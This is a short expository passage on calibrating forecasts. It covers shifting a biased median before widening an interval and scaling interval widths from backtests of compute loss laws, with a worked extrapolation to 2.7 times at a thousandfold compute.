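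The direction of the errors also matters. If outcomes were above the median eight times out of nine, widening the interval equally on both sides would leave its centre too low. The forecaster should first raise the median by the typical error and then recalculate the ratios. Cotra described the January forecast as another underestimate, which suggested such a correction, but the revised guess shows how easily a forecaster can overcorrect after one surprising measurement.

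The errors used to widen an interval also have to come from backtests that extrapolate about as far as the forecast does. Suppose backtests of a loss law suggest multiplying the interval's width by 1.2 at 10 times the largest fitted compute and by 1.8 at 100 times. The multiplier grows by half with that tenfold increase in compute, and the same growth would make it 2.7 at 1,000 times. Because 2.7 comes from extending a trend through two points, the forecaster should treat it as a rough guess and publish the original interval beside the widened one.
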